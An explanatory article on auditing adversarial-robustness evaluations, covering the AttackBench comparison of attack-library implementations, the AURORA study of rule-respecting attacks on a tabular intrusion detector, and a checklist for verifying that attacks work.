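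Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare implementations of the same attack. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from the inventors' own code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks (one undefended, one certified, two trained on adversarial examples and one with a defence that obfuscates gradients) and four ImageNet networks (an undefended ResNet-50 and three trained on adversarial examples).

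Each attack can use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counts the passes with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, in case the attack later loses it.

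Fixed-budget attacks such as APGD need an extra search to find the smallest perturbation. The benchmark runs them ten times per image. It doubles the perturbation limit after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one limit that works and one that doesn't, then uses a binary search between the two. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues kept each library's default settings with few exceptions, such as shortening the Carlini–Wagner attack, which by default runs far longer than the cap allows.

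### The optimality score on five images

For every image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These best-known distances give a security evaluation curve, which serves as an estimate of the best possible attack. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to this one:

score = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the limit at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve between 0 and ε₀. An attack that matches the best-known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

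Suppose there are five test images, with distances in brightness steps:

| Image | Best-known distance | Distance found by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (already mislabelled) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |

Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 4, so ρ·ε₀ = 3.2. The best-known curve falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at distances of 1, 2 and 3, which gives an area of 2.0. The attack's curve is at 0.8 up to a distance of 1, 0.6 up to 3 and 0.4 up to 4, which gives an area of 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The score is (3.2 − 2.4)/(3.2 − 2.0) = 67%.

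The attack's result on the hardest image doesn't affect its area below ε₀, because by definition no attack can beat the best-known distance. The attack could have failed on image 5 and still scored 67%. A single very robust image can also raise every score. If the best-known distance for image 5 were 20, the score would be 96%, even with the same results on the other images. At a limit of 2, an evaluator using this attack would still measure 60% robust accuracy where the best-known figure is 40%. Small differences between high scores can therefore matter.

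### Which attacks came closest

The benchmark averages the scores over the networks for each dataset. These attacks came first:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% each | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack from 2021. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. The benchmark's joint first authors each led the work on one of the winners, Cinà on σ-zero and Rony on DDN. This is less of a concern than it would be with a subjective score, because anyone can check whether a perturbation works and how large it is.

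No attack reached 100%, so combining several finds more weaknesses than running the best one. Under ℓ∞, the original code for FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, scored at least 95% on every CIFAR-10 network except the one with obfuscated gradients, where it scored 0.8% and APGD scored 93.2%. An evaluator who ran only FAB would have greatly overestimated that network's robustness.

The best attack implementations mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox and the inventors' own code. Those in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and DeepRobust did not consistently rank near the top.

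### APGD in the toolbox

The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues highlight is for APGD on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, where the original code scored 90.9% and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Their later summary attributes the higher score to AdvLib. The toolbox's version caused errors on 98.8% of images when its perturbations could be any size, but they were much larger than necessary.

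Cinà and colleagues read the code and traced the gap to a default setting. The toolbox starts APGD from five random points, while the original implementation starts it from one. With one start, the cap allows about 100 steps for each of the ten runs in the search. A run that fails from all five starts uses 500 steps, so two failures can reach the cap before the search gets to the smaller limits.

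This makes sense as far as it goes, but the results under other norms suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. These are the scores of both versions on CIFAR-10, with the toolbox's averages for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ calculated from its results on the individual networks:

| Norm | Original, all five networks | Toolbox, all five networks | Original, undefended network | Toolbox, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
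| ℓ1 | 90.9% | 25.6% | 96% | 12% |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 93.2% |

If the toolbox used five starts under every norm, they lowered its score on the undefended network by 2 points under ℓ2, so they probably don't explain all of the 84 points it lost under ℓ1. The original's ℓ1 score also came from APGD-ℓ1, which Croce and Hein adapted to that norm, while the toolbox ran plain APGD. The toolbox's attack averaged about 1,180 passes per image, fewer than the original's 1,530, so the cap can't have stopped it on every image. Running the toolbox's version with a single start would show how much of the gap comes from the number of starts.

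A score of 26% doesn't mean that the toolbox's APGD misses three quarters of all adversarial examples. An evaluator who wants robust accuracy at one perturbation limit, and has no cap on computation, runs the attack once per image, and the default five starts make it stronger. Five starts are a poor default only when the evaluator has to divide limited computation among many perturbation limits.

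### Other differences between implementations

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% under ℓ∞ and 36.2% under ℓ2, while AdvLib's version scored 97% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. They didn't test whether this causes the gap, and two other results give reason to doubt it. The original did slightly better than AdvLib on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ despite its loss, and it came first on ImageNet under ℓ1 with 98%.

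Some implementations waste computation. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows the gradient of a difference between two logits, which takes one backward pass, but some versions use two by computing each logit's gradient separately and subtracting. The toolbox's ℓ2 version used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and scored 84.8%, while AdvLib's used 999 of each and scored 96%. Without a cap on passes, the toolbox's version would mainly be slower.

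Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors, and they describe three:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack, a gradient-based relative of the Boundary Attack, crashes if the starting points don't all have wrong labels.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool can crash on a batch of images because it looks up a label that doesn't exist.
- Foolbox's version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, can crash under ℓ0 when it projects the perturbation.

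The benchmark's appendix reports a failure that would be easier to miss than a crash. When Torchattacks' APGD processed one image at a time, it was among the best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with a score of 98.5%. When it processed images in batches, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. An evaluator would have recorded an undefended network as almost perfectly robust. The fault may lie in how Torchattacks and the benchmark's wrapper work together, in which case ordinary users would never encounter it.

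By the score's formula, an attack that changes nothing should get 0%, but the benchmark gave this one 66%, more than the 56.2% it gave FGSM, which succeeded on 99.8% of images. Cinà and colleagues don't explain this. The rankings of weak attacks therefore need more caution than those of strong ones, whose high success rates support their scores.

### What the audit leaves out

AttackBench covers only untargeted, gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hope to lift it. The benchmark didn't test any library's version of HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, Square Attack or ZOO. Evaluators rely on such attacks when they suspect obfuscated gradients, so an undetected bug in one of them could be particularly misleading.

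Adding an attack to AttackBench is easy because scoring it requires only its own results and the stored best-known curve, but in September 2025 the project page still listed the original 20 attacks and 102 implementations. The scores are for library code from 2024 or earlier, and the toolbox has since had new releases, so users should check the current defaults before assuming that a problem remains.

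### Tables with rules

Most library attacks can change any input value slightly, which suits pixels but not every column in a table of network connections. The protocol, for example, has only a few possible values, and developers usually give each one its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can't set one of these columns to 0.3 or set two of them to 1.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much such rules matter using AURORA, their tool for running attacks with and without them. They tested a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a library for decision trees. The detector used two numerical and two categorical features and classified 99.3% of 1,000 samples correctly. The targeted attacks tried to make malicious traffic look harmless.

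Without the rules, HopSkipJump succeeded every time. But its untargeted version set columns that should contain only 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739, and no real connection could produce such a record. To discount impossible records, AURORA gives each attack a weight that depends on how far its typical perturbation exceeds a plausibility threshold T. For an excess x greater than T, the weight is

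T / (20·(x − T/2))

The targeted perturbations had a size of 145.6, which exceeded the threshold of 4.02 by 141.6 and gave a weight of 0.0014. The adjusted success rate was 0.14%.

| Targeted attack | Success rate | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 0.14% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired to fit the rules | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack, repaired to fit the rules | 12.2% | 12.2% |
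| A2PM | 84.5% | 84.5% |

A2PM accounts for the distribution of the data and follows the rules from the start. It took less than a second, while both versions of HopSkipJump took more than two and a half minutes. ZOO found nothing, probably because its steps are too small to change a decision tree's output.

AURORA also computes a robustness score from 0 to 100 by subtracting the average of three damage measures from 100. When the score was based on the most effective attack for each measure, the detector scored 73 with the image-style attacks and 13 with the attacks that follow the rules. An evaluator who used only the image-style attacks would have called a very weak model robust.

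The adjustment produces much of this difference. If the image-style attacks' success and misclassification rates had counted in full, the score would have been about 12, close to the correct result but for the wrong reason. Discarding impossible examples removes false alarms, but the evaluator then has to search among the possible ones. AURORA's default score of 65 for the second set is also misleading, because it averages over attacks, including ZOO. Carlini had criticised DeepSec for the same practice.

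The study covers one model with four features, and its rules concern only whole numbers and categories. Silva and colleagues leave other dependencies to future work, such as the limit that a connection's number of packets places on how many bytes it can carry. The repaired attacks may also be weaker than necessary, because AURORA fixes the records only after the search has ended.

### Checking an attack before trusting it

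The 2019 guidelines include a checklist, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* picks out three items: use adaptive attacks, use a varied set of attacks and verify that they have converged. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a 2022 paper by Pintor and colleagues, concerns faults in the attacks themselves. For example, Cinà and colleagues credit it with showing that some implementations return the last image they computed, even if an earlier one was better. Together with the results above, this suggests the following procedure, with the cheapest checks first:

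1. **Attack an undefended network.** Robust accuracy at the usual limits should be close to zero. If the inventors' code is available, run it on the same images and compare the sizes of the perturbations.
2. **Remove the size limit.** If some attacks still fail, the code or the gradient is probably at fault.
3. **Count the passes.** A gradient attack that makes no backward passes isn't working. Run a few images singly and in a batch, and investigate if the results differ.
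4. **Save the altered images and check them with separate code.** Confirm the label, the valid range and the distance from the original image. If the attack keeps only its last image, change it to keep the best one.
5. **Double the number of steps.** If robust accuracy falls noticeably, the attack had not converged. Cinà and colleagues consider 1,000 steps sufficient, citing Pintor and colleagues, but this may not hold for a defence that disturbs gradients.
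6. **Compare attacks that should have a fixed order.** An untargeted attack should succeed at least as often as a targeted one, and a white-box attack at least as often as one that sees only labels.
7. **Add different attacks and count the worst result for each image.** Include at least one that doesn't use gradients.
8. **Design an attack for the particular defence.**

The sixth check would have revealed a problem in Silva and colleagues' study. After repair, the untargeted Boundary Attack changed 9.4% of predictions and the targeted one changed 10.9%, so the untargeted attack must have missed some predictions that could be changed.

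Passing the first seven checks doesn't show that the attacks are strong enough, so the eighth step is necessary for any defence other than plain adversarial training.

### Whether evaluation is getting harder

In a 2025 position paper, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that problems in adversarial machine learning are becoming harder to solve and to evaluate. They write that progress was slow even on small perturbations of images, and that poor evaluations often held it back. They expect these difficulties to be worse for language models because the problems are less clearly defined.

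Most of the checks above depend on a plainly wrong label and a perturbation of measurable size. In the tabular intrusion data, researchers had to decide which records were possible before they could count an attack as successful, and the detector's score ranged from 13 to 73 depending on the attacks. Evaluators of models that answer in free text must similarly decide what counts as an error.

The claim is less convincing for image classifiers. An evaluator can now run AutoAttack with no tuning, compare the result with those of more than a hundred other models, and look up which implementations of an attack have done well. Experts still make mistakes, but others can often find them, as Fort did when he measured the perturbations in Zhang and colleagues' attack on "ensemble everything everywhere".
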